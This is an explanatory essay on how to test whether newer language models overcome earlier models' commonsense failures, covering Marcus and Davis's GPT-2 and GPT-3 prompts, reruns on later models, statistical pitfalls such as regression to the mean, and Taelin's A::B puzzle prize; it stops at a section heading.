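# Testing whether new language models have overcome their predecessors' failures

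## What the challenge asks for

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous amounts of text to continue whatever text a user gives them. Since about 2020, people who doubt that these models reason or understand have relied largely on short questions, or prompts, that a child could answer but current models could not. People who expect the technology to keep improving have given the same questions to the next model and found that it answers them correctly. Neither side has had much reason to change its mind, because nobody agreed beforehand which questions counted or how well a later model had to answer them.

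In March 2023, just after OpenAI released GPT-4, a contributor to LessWrong, an online forum about AI and reasoning, made a short proposal for fixing this. The contributor had tried GPT-4 on 15 old prompts from Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and probably the best-known critic of language models, and it got all 15 right. The contributor then asked Marcus for new prompts that would "make GPT-4 look dumb" and would "mostly continue to work for GPT-5", which OpenAI had not yet released.

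The request grew out of *The Trouble with AI*, an episode of Sam Harris's podcast released on 7 March 2023. In it, Marcus and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, discussed the limits of deep learning, the method of training large neural networks that underlies all these models. The contributor understood both guests to doubt that current methods could reach artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine with the breadth of ability of a person. Part of their evidence was a series of attacks on KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human. AI Stories' *How He Crushed a Superhuman Go-Playing AI 14 Games to 1* recounts how the researcher Kellin Pelrine beat it. The request went only to Marcus, which seems fair because, as another reader of the post pointed out, Russell had been much less certain and had pushed back when Marcus called the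 matter obvious.

### Why the second condition matters

The first condition is easy to meet, because anyone who spends an afternoon with a model can find something it gets wrong. In *My Bet* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander described the cycle that follows. A developer shows off a new model, a critic finds simple tasks that it fails and concludes that they need real intelligence, a bigger model does those tasks, and the critic moves on to slightly harder ones. Neither side can lose, because the critic chooses questions after seeing the model and can always find some that it fails, while the optimist reruns questions that the critic no longer relies on.

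The second condition requires the critic to choose the questions before anyone can try them on the successor, meaning a later model from the same developer or the same line of technology. This makes the criticism falsifiable, because the critic specifies in advance a result that would count against it. If GPT-5 answers most of the prompts, the critic's specific claim was wrong, even if GPT-5 fails on new ones. The commitment also protects the critic, because if GPT-5 still fails the original prompts, nobody can object that the critic searched for failures after the model became available.

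GPT-5 arrived in August 2025, almost two and a half years later. Marcus (2025), in *GPT-5*, called it "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming". An overall verdict can't replace the test, which needs a list of prompts written while GPT-4 was the newest model.

Separating a single question from the weakness behind it helps show what a pass by GPT-5 would refute. Someone in the same LessWrong discussion asked GPT-4 for the third letter of the third word of "this sentence", meaning the question itself, which began "What is the". The right answer is "e", but GPT-4 used the word "third" instead of "the" and answered "i". An *item* is a question like this together with the rule for marking the answer. The *class of failure* is the general kind of mistake the item illustrates, and people disagreed about what it was here. Marcus took such errors to mean that GPT-4 could not understand the word "third".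 Others noted that GPT-4 could give the third digit of the third three-digit prime (7, from 107), and suspected a problem with how models handle the letters inside words. The two diagnoses lead to different predictions about GPT-5, and one wrong answer isn't enough to tell which is right.

Marcus's claim has always been about classes of failure. In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, a reply to Alexander, he granted that GPT-3 was more likely than GPT-2 to answer any given example correctly, but he saw no reason to think that the underlying problem had gone away. Alexander quotes this passage in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*. Marcus may well be right, but a claim of this kind can survive correct answers to any number of individual examples, and unless the person making it adds something, no later model could count against it. The 2023 request asks Marcus to make that addition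 by choosing the examples that represent the class.

In a follow-up in the LessWrong discussion, one participant restated Marcus's view as a claim that certain classes of problem, including physical, social and biological reasoning and keeping track of objects, are hard for language models and will stay hard. The reply was that, if so, someone should be able to build a benchmark (a fixed set of items with a common marking scheme) that models keep failing year after year. This is a tougher demand than the original one, since the failure has to persist across a whole series of models. But developers train on well-known benchmarks, so models can learn to pass a benchmark while still having the weakness it was built to test. A worthwhile benchmark would draw new items from the same class of problem for each new model.

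### How a model produces an answer

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a chunk of text such as a short word or part of a longer one. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling, adds it to the text and starts again. A setting called temperature controls how much the draw favours the leading candidates. If token i has score zᵢ and the temperature is T, its probability is

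pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose that at T = 1 the right token is nine times as likely as the only plausible wrong one. Halving the temperature raises that ratio to 81, and doubling it lowers the ratio to three. At T = 1 the model will pick the wrong token about one time in ten, and because every later token builds on the earlier ones, one wrong token can spoil the whole answer. The same prompt can therefore fail on one run and pass on the next with no change in the model.

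Even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the top-scoring token, a model on an ordinary server can give different answers to the same prompt. Thinking Machines (2025), in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to one of Alibaba's Qwen models 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight as New York City. The answers differ because computers round when they add, so the order of the additions slightly changes the total, and that order depends on how many other requests the server is handling. When two tokens are nearly tied, this is enough to change which one scores higher. With software that kept the order fixed, all 1,000 answers were identical.

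How much this matters for a test depends on the items. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), a set of 200 multiple-choice questions that models answer using scientific simulation software, includes four runs of GPT-5.1 on every question. On 59% of the questions, the model was right in some runs and wrong in others. Tool use probably adds to this variation, since each extra step is another chance for runs to diverge. By contrast, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, found that two samples from a small Qwen model differed in correctness only 6.6% of the time on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

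Even moderate flipping between right and wrong answers can mislead a critic who tries each prompt once. If a model gets each of 100 prompts wrong one time in five, a single pass will turn up about 20 failures. If the same model tries those 20 again, it will get about 16 right without having improved. Items picked for one bad result tend to do better when rerun, which statisticians call regression to the mean. Some of the apparent progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5 on a list of embarrassing prompts would therefore appear even if GPT-4 were simply tested again.

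### What changes from one model to the next

Between generations, a developer can enlarge the network, train it on more or better text, and change the later stage of training, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for good answers. Newer models can also reason before answering by writing out their working, often at length. This could make a large difference on an item like the third-letter question, since a model that numbers the words first is less likely to make a mistake.

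Outsiders often can't tell which of these things changed. Marcus complained in *GPT-4's successes, and GPT-4's failures* that OpenAI had not disclosed the model's size, design or training data, and that nobody could therefore predict which problems it would fail. The complaint is reasonable, and a critic might give it as a reason for declining the 2023 request. But someone who holds that a weakness comes with the whole approach is predicting that it will persist whatever OpenAI changes within that approach, and shouldn't need the details.

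A better model doesn't improve on everything, either. Faghih and colleagues measured the share of equivalent wordings of each question that a model answered correctly, before and after a change. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, moving to a larger model raised the share for 24% of questions on average and lowered it for 5%. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, switching on reasoning in Qwen3 models made 25% of questions easier for the models and 32% harder, and average accuracy fell by three points. These are mostly small models, and the mix of gains and losses could be quite different for a model like GPT-5. But the 2023 test can't detect backsliding, where a successor fails an item that its predecessor passed, because it includes only items that GPT-4 failed.

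The training data can also come to include the critic's own items, or discussion of them, which is called *contamination*. Marcus's prompts for GPT-3, for example, were on public web pages well before GPT-4 came out. Some readers of the LessWrong post suspected that OpenAI had trained on them deliberately. One pointed out that those pages mostly reproduced GPT-3's wrong answers, so simply including them in the training data would not obviously teach a model the right ones. Deliberate training on a known failure, however, might fix that failure without fixing related ones. A model drilled on finding letters in words might still be as bad as ever at counting words. The 2023 request is vulnerable to this problem, because if a critic publishes the prompts, OpenAI has two years to work on them, and if the critic keeps them private, nobody else can check the commitment.

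### What the wording leaves open

The request is two clauses long, too brief to serve as a protocol. Anyone running the test would first have to make several choices, some of which could decide the outcome.

The number of prompts matters. Suppose GPT-5 fails three in ten of the kind of questions that stumped GPT-4, so it has overcome most of the weakness. On a list of three independent prompts, it would still fail at least two about 22% of the time, and the critic would win by luck. On a list of 15 such prompts, the chance that it fails eight or more is about 5%.

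"Mostly" also needs a number. The natural measure is persistence, the share of the earlier model's failures that the successor still shows, and "mostly" would naturally mean more than half. Because answers to the same question can vary, the challenge also needs a rule for what counts as failing a single item. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o each of 198 graduate-level science questions 100 times. The model passed about 30% of the questions when passing meant being right all 100 times, and a little under half when it meant being right at least 51 times. The first rule suits an engineer who can't tolerate errors, while the second suits a user who can ask several times and take the majority answer. For the challenge, both sides need to fix the pass criterion, the score at which a failure counts as overcome, before GPT-5 takes the test.

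The result also depends on who marks the answers. In *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (2022), Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis reported 157 tests, which they marked as 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 "flawed" answers. GPT-3 failed 45% of the tests if the flawed answers count as passes, and 55% if they count as failures. Whether the prompts "mostly" worked therefore depends on 16 judgement calls made by the critics themselves. "Look dumb" is also imprecise. It suggests questions that ordinary people find easy, which somebody would have to confirm by giving people the same test.

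Rewording may be the most consequential gap. Changing the prompts a little is a standard guard against contamination, but it also changes the results. Meincke and colleagues found one question on which GPT-4o did 61 percentage points better when the prompt began with "Please" than when it began with "I order you", and another on which it did 63 points worse. Over the full set of questions, the differences cancelled out. Faghih and colleagues found that in 11 of 12 comparisons, answers to different wordings of a question disagreed more often than repeated answers to the same wording. A model was therefore more likely to be right at least once, and less likely to be right every time, across five wordings than across five tries at one wording. Letting people reword a prompt repeatedly makes it easier for a critic to find a failure and for a defender to find a success.

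A defender would also want a say in *elicitation*, the prompting, sampling and working space a tester uses to get a model's best performance. For instance, a model may fail a multi-step problem when told to answer at once but solve it when allowed to work through the steps. GPT-5 came with both quick and slower reasoning modes, so the name "GPT-5" alone doesn't specify which mode to test.

The request, read most plainly, calls for a *replay*, in which the tester puts the third-letter question and everything else on the list to GPT-5 and counts the failures. Marcus's view of lasting classes of failure fits more naturally with a *new search*, in which the tester may look for new failures in GPT-5, for example by trying other questions about the positions of words and letters until it answers one wrongly. GPT-5 could pass the replay and still fail the new search.

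## The commonsense prompts of Marcus and Davis, from GPT-2 to GPT-4

The 15 prompts that GPT-4 passed in March 2023 came from two lists published in 2020, the first by Marcus alone and the second by Marcus and Davis. People have since given parts of the lists to two versions of GPT-3, to GPT-4 and to later models. Davis and Marcus also published nearly all their raw results, so readers can check how much of the apparent progress was real and how much came from how each side chose its questions.

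### The two lists

In January 2020 Marcus published *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* in The Gradient, an online magazine about AI. He treated GPT-2 as a test of John Locke's idea that the mind starts as a blank slate and learns nearly everything from experience. The model had almost no built-in knowledge of language or the world, and OpenAI had trained it on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million websites. Marcus reasoned that if Locke was right, a model like this should learn to think.

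Some of GPT-2's completions were impressive. When a prompt's narrator had grown up in Athens, the model filled in "Greek" as the language the narrator spoke fluently. But Marcus also gave it the prompt "I have four plates and put one cookie on each", followed by the start of a sentence giving the total, and GPT-2 made the total "24, 5 as a topping and 2 as the filling". It also gave five as the total of two trophies and another trophy, and Creole as the language a person from Mykonos would speak fluently. Marcus concluded that the experiment had failed so far and that researchers should consider investing in different approaches.

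Marcus also wrote in the essay that GPT-2's answers varied wildly from one trial to the next on essentially every question he examined. In one prompt, he stated that a man came from Delphi and that Delphi was in Greece, then asked for the man's likely language. The three continuations he printed were Greek, Latin and Coptic Arabic. A reader who saw only the first would have counted a pass, and Marcus printed only one continuation for most of his other prompts.

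GPT-3 came out a few months later. In *GPT-3, Bloviator*, an article for MIT Technology Review, Marcus and Davis (2020) presented six failures, each of a different kind: biological, physical, social and psychological reasoning, keeping track of objects and people, and non sequiturs. In the biological example, "you" add a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, can't smell it because of a cold, and drink it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In the social example, GPT-3 had a lawyer with stained suit trousers go to court in a bathing suit, where a bailiff politely showed the way to the courtroom.

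Two of the six prompts were older than GPT-3. In one, the narrator has dropped some clothes off at the dry cleaner's and not yet collected them, and asks, "Where are my clothes?" Marcus had already tried this on GPT-2. GPT-3 replied, "I have a lot of clothes." The other came from a 1972 doctoral thesis by Eugene Charniak. Janet wants to buy Jack a toy top, but Penny says he already has one and starts to say what he will do. The natural ending is that he will make Janet take it back, but GPT-3 wrote "He will get a top." Marcus and Davis wrote that after nearly 50 years the example was still beyond AI.

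### What the totals measured

The six failures came from a larger set that Marcus and Davis (2020) published in full in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*. OpenAI had not given them access to GPT-3, so Douglas Summers-Stay, a colleague who had access, ran the tests. The 157 runs covered about 80 distinct examples. He ran almost every example twice, once at temperature zero and once with the settings he preferred for his own work, including a temperature of 0.7. Marcus and Davis warned that their totals of 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers were "essentially meaningless".

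Marcus and Davis had good reasons for the warning. They had designed the prompts to be hard, and had first tried them on AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on some version of GPT-3. Whenever the game gave a reasonable answer, they dropped the prompt and kept no record of it. Nobody can calculate from the 70 failures how often GPT-3 failed at common sense, because they might have discarded ten prompts for each one they kept, or almost none.

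The game's version of GPT-3 had failed every prompt in the set during the pretest, yet the ordinary version passed 45% of the runs. Some of that gap must come from differences between the two versions, and some is probably regression to the mean.

The set also included near-duplicates and typing errors, and one typing error changed a result. A prompt about jury selection described 60 potential jurors, 38 of whom were released. GPT-3 gave the correct number remaining, 22, but when the prompt ended with a stray space, it gave a jury of twelve.

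Many of the prompts were story openings with no single right continuation. In one, a diner without a spoon tries to drink soup with eyeglasses. GPT-3 had the diner ask a neighbour to share a spoon, which Marcus and Davis marked as a failure because nobody does that in a restaurant. This seems harsh, since the prompt itself describes something nobody does. Other failures, such as the arithmetic ones, are indisputable.

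### Alexander's replay

For *My Bet*, Alexander reran nine of the prompts GPT-2 had failed and the six from Technology Review on a newer version of GPT-3 in June 2022, keeping the original wording. On the GPT-2 prompts, the newer model scored between five and seven out of nine, depending on how strictly one marks it. It correctly counted four cookies and three trophies and gave Greek as the language of the person from Mykonos. It still failed a prompt in which a bottle breaks and "all the water comes out", answering that a third of a litre was left in the bottle.

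Alexander gave the model 4.5 out of 6 on the GPT-3 prompts. It completed four prompts correctly, those about the juice, the clothes left at the dry cleaner's, the dining table too wide for a doorway, and the lemonade stirred with a cigarette. He gave half a mark for the lawyer prompt because the answer now treated a bathing suit as abnormal court attire but suggested that an apology might smooth things over. The model failed the toy top prompt again, this time with "He will like a bottom."

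On the stricter count, this comes to 9.5 out of 15, or 63%. Alexander later asked a five-year-old the same questions, and she scored 73%. One child is a weak human baseline, but nobody has offered another for these prompts. Her score makes "look dumb" a less obvious description of the 2022 model than of GPT-2.

Alexander also paired the prompts with conceptually similar ones, in case OpenAI had patched Marcus's examples by hand, and found no sign that it had. He also reworded some of the prompts that the model had failed. Asked to complete a sentence about keys left in a pub, the model put them in the narrator's purse. Given a clearer version, it answered that the keys would be gone by morning. A third version, written as a question and answer, finally produced "on the table in the bar".

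The rewording shows that the model could produce the right answer, but it got extra attempts only on the items it had failed. Marcus and Davis anticipated this problem in their 2020 article. They got GPT-3 to call the juice mixture safe by turning the story into a multiple-choice question, but objected that nobody can know in advance which wording will work.

Alexander concluded that each failure Marcus offered was corrected within a year or two, so none of them could be evidence of a permanent limit. The claim that all were corrected is a little too strong, since by Alexander's own marking, at least two of the nine GPT-2 prompts still caused problems. He was careful about the claim regarding limits, writing that Marcus might be right that language models lack some essential kind of intelligence, but that the examples didn't show it.

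Davis and Marcus objected that Alexander's choice of prompts kept him from seeing any backsliding. The same choice may also have introduced regression to the mean, and it's possible to calculate how much.

### How much an unchanged model appears to improve

Suppose that a model passes a given item with probability p, and that its answers on separate runs are independent. The chance that it fails the item once is 1 − p, and the chance that it fails and then passes is p(1 − p). Now average over all the items that a critic tries, writing E for the average. The critic keeps the items that failed. If the same model takes those items again, the share it passes will be, on average,

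E[p(1 − p)] / E[1 − p]

Say the model passes half the items with probability 0.2 and the other half with probability 0.8. Then p(1 − p) is 0.16 for every item, and the average of 1 − p is 0.5. Dividing gives 0.32, so a model that hasn't changed will appear to fix 32% of its failures.

The result depends on how much the items differ. If the average pass rate is μ and the variance of p across items is σ², the same expression becomes

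μ − σ² / (1 − μ)

When all the items are equally hard, the variance is zero and an unchanged model passes its old failures at its overall rate, μ. If the model instead always passes or always fails each item, it passes none of its old failures. The overall pass rate is therefore an upper limit on the spurious improvement to expect, which is useful when nobody has run the items more than once.

The closest figure to an overall pass rate for the GPT-2 prompts is GPT-2's 20.6% on a pilot benchmark that Marcus presented in December 2019 and mentions in The Gradient. If the nine prompts were about as hard as that benchmark, an unchanged GPT-2 should pass about two at most on a rerun, and would pass five or more only about 2% of the time. Alexander's count of five to seven passes is therefore a real improvement, even on his strictest marking.

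Alexander's score on the GPT-3 prompts is much weaker evidence. With an overall pass rate of 45%, the ceiling is 2.7 out of six, and a model at the ceiling would still get four or more right about one time in four. The 2020 log also shows that two of his four clear passes were on prompts that the original GPT-3 had already passed in August 2020. Marcus and Davis ran the dining table prompt at both temperature settings, and GPT-3 passed it at 0.7 by suggesting that "you" take the table apart. It passed the cigarette prompt at temperature zero. The article printed the failing run in each case.

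In the full log, Summers-Stay ran 75 prompts at both temperature settings, and Marcus and Davis marked 67 of those runs as failures. In 22 of the 67 cases (33%), the model passed the same prompt at the other setting. That is very close to the 32% in the worked example, but partly by luck, because GPT-3 did much better at temperature zero. At zero it passed 44% of the prompts it had failed at 0.7, but at 0.7 it passed only 15% of those it had failed at zero. Five of the six published failures came from temperature zero, so if Alexander used a higher temperature, 15% may be closer to the right allowance. A reasonable estimate for his six prompts is one to three spurious fixes.

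### The full rerun of 2022

Within days of Alexander's post, Davis and Marcus reran the whole set, minus a couple of duplicates, on text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3. Their design was better than Alexander's because rerunning the old passes as well as the old failures doesn't favour either side. The success rate rose only from 45% to 50%. They reported that the model gave fewer bizarre answers and went off topic less, but that under strict marking there had been "only a slight improvement".

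The comparison is flawed, however, because the 2020 figure combines runs at two temperature settings, while in 2022 Davis and Marcus used only the default of 0.7. Separating the marks by setting gives a different result.

| Run | Temperature | Successes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus and Davis, August 2020 | 0 | 48 of 82 | 59% |
| Marcus and Davis, August 2020 | 0.7 | 23 of 75 | 31% |
| Davis and Marcus, June 2022 | 0.7 | 40 of 80 | 50% |

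At temperature 0.7, success rose from 31% for the older model to 50% for the 2022 model. The overall increase is only five points because the 2020 average also includes runs at temperature zero, where the older model did better than the newer one did at 0.7. The 2022 model's success rate at temperature zero is unknown.

Comparing the runs example by example supports the larger figure. Of the 74 examples with results at the 0.7 setting in both years, 19 went from a failure or a flawed answer in 2020 to a success in 2022, and five went the other way. If the model hadn't changed, these two numbers should be about equal, because failing and then passing has the same probability, p(1 − p), as passing and then failing. A split at least as uneven as 19 to 5 would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

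This evidence has limits. Summers-Stay's settings differed from the 2022 defaults in more than temperature. Several of the examples are variants of one another, so they aren't independent. The same two critics graded both sets of answers, knowing which model had produced them. Still, the 2022 model had probably improved by a good deal more than the headline suggests.

Strict marking also held the score down. In one prompt, a woman is looking for a dog, and her friend has one that the friend's daughter, Katie, is allergic to. The 2022 model had the woman adopt the dog, as Marcus and Davis wanted, but added that the dog and Katie had been best friends ever since. They marked the whole answer as a failure. On the lawyer prompt, Alexander got nearly the same answer as Marcus and Davis, but he scored it as half right and they scored it as wrong.

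#### Backsliding

Davis and Marcus also looked for backsliding. Given the prompt "There are six frogs on a log. Two leave, but three join," GPT-3 correctly gave the new number of frogs as seven in 2020, but in 2022 it gave five. Davis and Marcus argued that developers aim for better average scores, and that nothing in the training guarantees that a new model will keep every old ability.

The general point is right, but the frog example doesn't establish it. GPT-3 answered this prompt once in 2020, at temperature zero, and once in 2022, at 0.7. An unlucky sample at the higher temperature could explain the difference. Regression to the mean affects passes as well as failures, and in the worked example above, an unchanged model would fail 32% of the items it had passed once.

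A prompt about finding a bridge makes a better case for backsliding. A hotel keeper gives directions and warns that anyone who reaches a huge Masonic lodge in Gloucester has gone too far. The walker daydreams, then looks up and sees the lodge. In 2020, GPT-3 understood the situation at both settings, and Marcus and Davis counted one of the answers among its more impressive successes. The 2022 model told the walker to keep going north. Even here, the newer model was run only once, so several more runs would be needed to tell backsliding from bad luck.

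#### The failures that didn't move

Four of the prompts are about what an astronaut on the Moon sees when she looks towards the Earth during an eclipse. In two of them, she is on the far side, from which the Earth is never visible. GPT-3 failed all eight runs of these prompts in 2020, and the newer version failed all four in 2022.

The 2023 request calls for prompts like these. If a model almost never passes an item, regression to the mean adds almost nothing to its score on a rerun, so a later pass is much stronger evidence of improvement. Running each prompt several times helps a critic find such items. In the set with pass probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, keeping only the items that the model fails three times in a row lowers the rate of spurious fixes from 32% to 21%, close to the minimum of 20%. But the eclipse prompts weren't among the six in Technology Review, so neither Alexander's replay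 nor the GPT-4 test that copied it included them.

### GPT-4 and the six classes of failure

The LessWrong contributor tested GPT-4 on 15 prompts from Alexander's post. It got all of them right, including the one about the toy top, which goes back to Charniak's thesis half a century earlier. Luck can't plausibly explain the perfect score, because a model with the 63% pass rate that Alexander found in 2022 would get all 15 right about once in a thousand attempts.

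GPT-4 had slightly easier conditions than GPT-3 had in 2020. The contributor first asked it to complete the prompts in 50 words or less and told it that short answers were better. This left less room for rambling after a good start, which had lost GPT-3 many marks. The prompts may also have appeared in GPT-4's training data. One reader tried a couple of reworded versions and reported that GPT-4 did just as well, which is only slightly reassuring.

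In his 2022 reply to Alexander, Marcus had already accepted that newer models could solve several of the examples, but he denied that they had solved the general problems. He listed six classes of failure (biological, physical, social and practical reasoning, tracking objects and individuals, and non sequiturs) and asked whether anyone would seriously claim that a model had solved one of them. He attributed the failures to a lack of cognitive models of the world and offered to bet that GPT-4 would show the same failures.

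The evidence supported Marcus on the GPT-3 of 2022. Half the answers in the full rerun were still wrong or flawed. In physical reasoning, the largest group, the newer model passed nine of 21 comparable examples at the 0.7 setting, up from five, so it had improved but had plainly not solved this class of problems. Marcus's complaint about the small number of examples was also fair. He and Davis had depended on other people's access to GPT-3, and he compared their method to a game of 20 questions, which could support a strong hunch but not certainty about any particular prompt.

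The GPT-4 result is stronger evidence against Marcus's claim, though how strong depends on what the claim is. The six prompts from Technology Review each test a different kind of problem, and GPT-4 passed all six. This shows that a language model can answer such questions, but GPT-3 had already passed too many of them for Marcus to hold that none could. His claim has to be about how often models fail, and one prompt of each kind is very little evidence about that. A model that fails 30% of new questions of every kind would still pass all six prompts about 12% of the time.

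The 15 prompts are more informative together than individually. If they were a random sample of commonsense prompts of this difficulty, and GPT-4 hadn't seen them before, then passing all 15 would be unlikely with a failure rate above roughly 18%. The 2022 model's failure rate on the same prompts was about twice that. GPT-4 may still make mistakes of all six kinds, but it is hard to defend the claim that nothing important has changed since GPT-3. Marcus came close to making that claim in 2022, when he described the progress from GPT-2 onwards as "zero qualitative change".

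In *Will future deep learning models*, the psychologist Steven Pinker, another sceptic, thought it possible but doubtful that each enlarged GPT would avoid the blunders Marcus and Davis had found in the one before. He thought enormous training sets could at best compensate for the lack of a world model. GPT-4 proved his doubt wrong on the published blunders. Pinker added that success wouldn't show that human language works like a GPT or that the models were approaching general intelligence, and no score on these prompts could settle either question.

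The obvious next step was to run all 80 examples, including the eclipses, several times each on GPT-4. This would have cost very little and shown whether the failures had become rare in every class or had only disappeared from the famous examples. Davis's list, *Reports on Informal Experiments*, runs to July 2025 and includes no such rerun. After June 2022, his entries cover other subjects, including mathematics and science problems, poetic metre and generated images.

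### The argument since GPT-4

Both sides have kept arguing in much the same way. In early 2025 Marcus asked the free version of ChatGPT for a table of every US state, and it left some out. Another LessWrong contributor gave the same request to o1, a model that reasons before answering and was then available to paying users, and got all 50. Marcus had found a real error in a widely used product, but he hadn't tested the best model available, so the error was little evidence of the technology's limits.

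That July, after Alexander declared that he had won a bet about AI-generated pictures, a commenter on his blog reported that current models could handle the reasoning examples in Marcus's GPT-2 essay. One example was a prompt saying that everyone in Springfield loves Susan and that Peter lives there. GPT-2 had continued it by saying that Peter hadn't known Susan was a ghost. The newer model answered that Peter loves Susan and set out the logic in symbols. Marcus replied that public examples are a poor test of broad ability because developers can train on them.

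Marcus expanded on this the next day in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*. He accepted that image generators had mastered the particular prompts in the bet, but reported that he had needed less than an hour to find half a dozen new failures. In one, the image model in GPT-4o failed four times in a row to draw a line of figures that included a one-armed person and a three-headed bear. Alexander replied in *Open Thread 390* that the model also succeeded on other prompts of about the same difficulty, and that anyone could check this.

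These two statements don't conflict. A model can succeed on most new prompts of a given kind and still fail six that a determined critic finds in an hour. To tell whether the weakness is shrinking, we would need to know how many prompts Marcus tried before he found six failures, and how many he would have needed with the previous model. He didn't give either number, just as he and Davis kept no count of the prompts that AI Dungeon answered well in 2020.

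When GPT-5 came out, Marcus wrote that the problems he had been pointing out for a quarter of a century still lingered. GPT-5 struggled to follow the rules of chess, he said, and image generation still had trouble with parts and wholes. He blames the chess mistakes on the lack of a world model, which he also blamed for the earlier failures on the cookie and grape juice prompts. But these tasks are different from the ones on the 2020 lists, apart from some overlap between following a chess position and keeping track of objects. GPT-5 could fail at both and still answer all the old commonsense prompts correctly.

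## The A::B puzzle and its $10,000 prize

Both sides could argue about how the commonsense prompts were worded and marked, and about how many right answers were enough. In April 2024 the programmer Victor Taelin posted a puzzle on Twitter that leaves much less to argue about, because a short program can generate new examples and mark the answers. He called it "A simple puzzle GPTs will NEVER solve", and soon offered $10,000 to anyone who could prove him wrong.

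Taelin used "GPTs" to mean every model that uses the transformer, a 2017 network design that underlies nearly all current language models. His post, reproduced on the prediction market page *Will GPT-5 be able to solve A::B system puzzles consistently*, described the puzzle as one most children could learn and solve in a minute. He took the models' failure to show that they couldn't reason at all outside their training data and would never produce new science. His claim therefore covered every later model of the same design, however large.

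### How the puzzle works

The puzzle has four symbols: A#, #A, B# and #B. (Taelin calls them tokens, but a language model may read each one as two or more of its own tokens.) A sequence changes only where two neighbours have their # signs facing each other, and four rules cover those cases:

- A# #A: both symbols vanish.
- B# #B: both symbols vanish.
- A# #B becomes #B A#.
- B# #A becomes #A B#.

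The solver applies the rules until no two # signs face each other. Here is one way to work through A# A# B# #A B# #B #A:

| Step | Pair | Change | Sequence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B# #B | vanishes | A# A# B# #A #A |
| 2 | B# #A | swaps | A# A# #A B# #A |
| 3 | A# #A | vanishes | A# B# #A |
| 4 | B# #A | swaps | A# #A B# |
| 5 | A# #A | vanishes | B# |

The answer is B#, and taking the pairs in a different order gives the same result. Each step is easy, but a solver who writes out every step has to copy the rest of the sequence correctly each time, and one mistake can make every later step wrong.

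A shortcut is to treat A# and #A as opening and closing round brackets, and B# and #B as square ones, except that the two types can overlap freely. The solver cancels every matched pair, then writes the leftover closing symbols in their original order, followed by the leftover opening ones. In the example, both pairs of A symbols match and #B matches the B# just before it, which leaves the other B#.

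### What each rule of the prize was for

In *A::B Prompting Challenge*, Taelin asked for a prompt that would get a model to solve random 12-symbol sequences at least 90% of the time. Entrants could write up to 8,000 tokens of instructions, including any worked examples.

Random sequences guard against memorised answers. There are 4¹² (about 16.8 million) possible sequences of 12 symbols, far too many to list in a prompt. Fixed puzzles lack this protection. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), researchers made small edits to existing puzzles so that the answers became obvious, and leading models that did well on the hard originals did badly on the easy versions. Random selection also stops people from choosing convenient examples. One entrant defended a prompt by showing ChatGPT's correct answer to a sequence in which no # signs faced each other, so the model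 only had to copy it. Only about one in 300 random 12-symbol sequences can be solved by copying.

The model had to be a public transformer released before the challenge, and entrants couldn't train it further. These rules excluded specialist models built to win, so the contest tested what existing models could do. Taelin also banned running code, because a model could then solve the puzzle with a few lines of Python, which would show only that it could write them.

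The rules allowed answers of up to 32,000 tokens, so a model had room to write out its working. A 12-symbol sequence can take up to 36 steps, and a model that must answer immediately has to do them all in the computation for a few tokens. Some models stopped well before the rules required. One entry for a smaller second prize solved eight of 12 sequences, and three of its four misses came from hitting a 4,096-token limit.

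#### Committing to a prompt in advance

Taelin wanted to reward the earliest valid entry without letting rivals copy it, so he had entrants commit to their prompts with a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of digits and letters called a hash. Anyone can compute the hash from the text, but nobody can feasibly recover the text from the hash or find a different text with the same one. Each entrant posted the hash of a prompt, along with the model and temperature, and was to publish the prompt itself on the deadline day. Other people could then recompute the hash to check that the prompt hadn't changed. Even a stray blank line changes the hash, which is probably why one entrant's prompt at first didn't seem to match.

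The same method would have helped with the 2023 request to Marcus. A critic could have posted the hash of a list of prompts while GPT-4 was new and revealed the list when GPT-5 came out. OpenAI couldn't have trained on a list it hadn't seen, and nobody could have accused the critic of altering it. But the critic would have to stick to one hash, since someone who posts 20 can reveal whichever list best supports their case. Hashing also wouldn't hide prompts that the critic had already tried on OpenAI's own servers.

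### How sharp the pass criterion was

To win, a prompt had to solve 45 of 50 random sequences. If its true accuracy is p and the results are independent, the chance of this is

P = Σₖ C(50, k) pᵏ (1 − p)⁵⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 45 to 50

where C(50, k) is the number of ways to choose which k sequences it solves.

| True accuracy | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 80% | 5% |
| 85% | 22% |
| 90% | 62% |
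| 95% | 96% |

A prompt with 80% accuracy would almost certainly lose, and one with 95% accuracy would almost certainly win. But a prompt with exactly the 90% accuracy that Taelin asked for would lose 38% of the time, so a careful entrant needed a more accurate prompt.

Taelin also let people enter as often as they liked, which made a lucky win more likely. If someone submitted ten prompts, each with a true accuracy of 80% and each tested on fresh sequences, the chance of at least one passing would be about 39%. Anyone who sets a pass criterion should therefore also set the number of attempts.

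The second prize, worth $2,500, used a much less precise test, which required at least 10 correct answers out of 12. If the sequences were all equally hard, a prompt with 80% accuracy would pass 56% of the time.

### Winning with the same models

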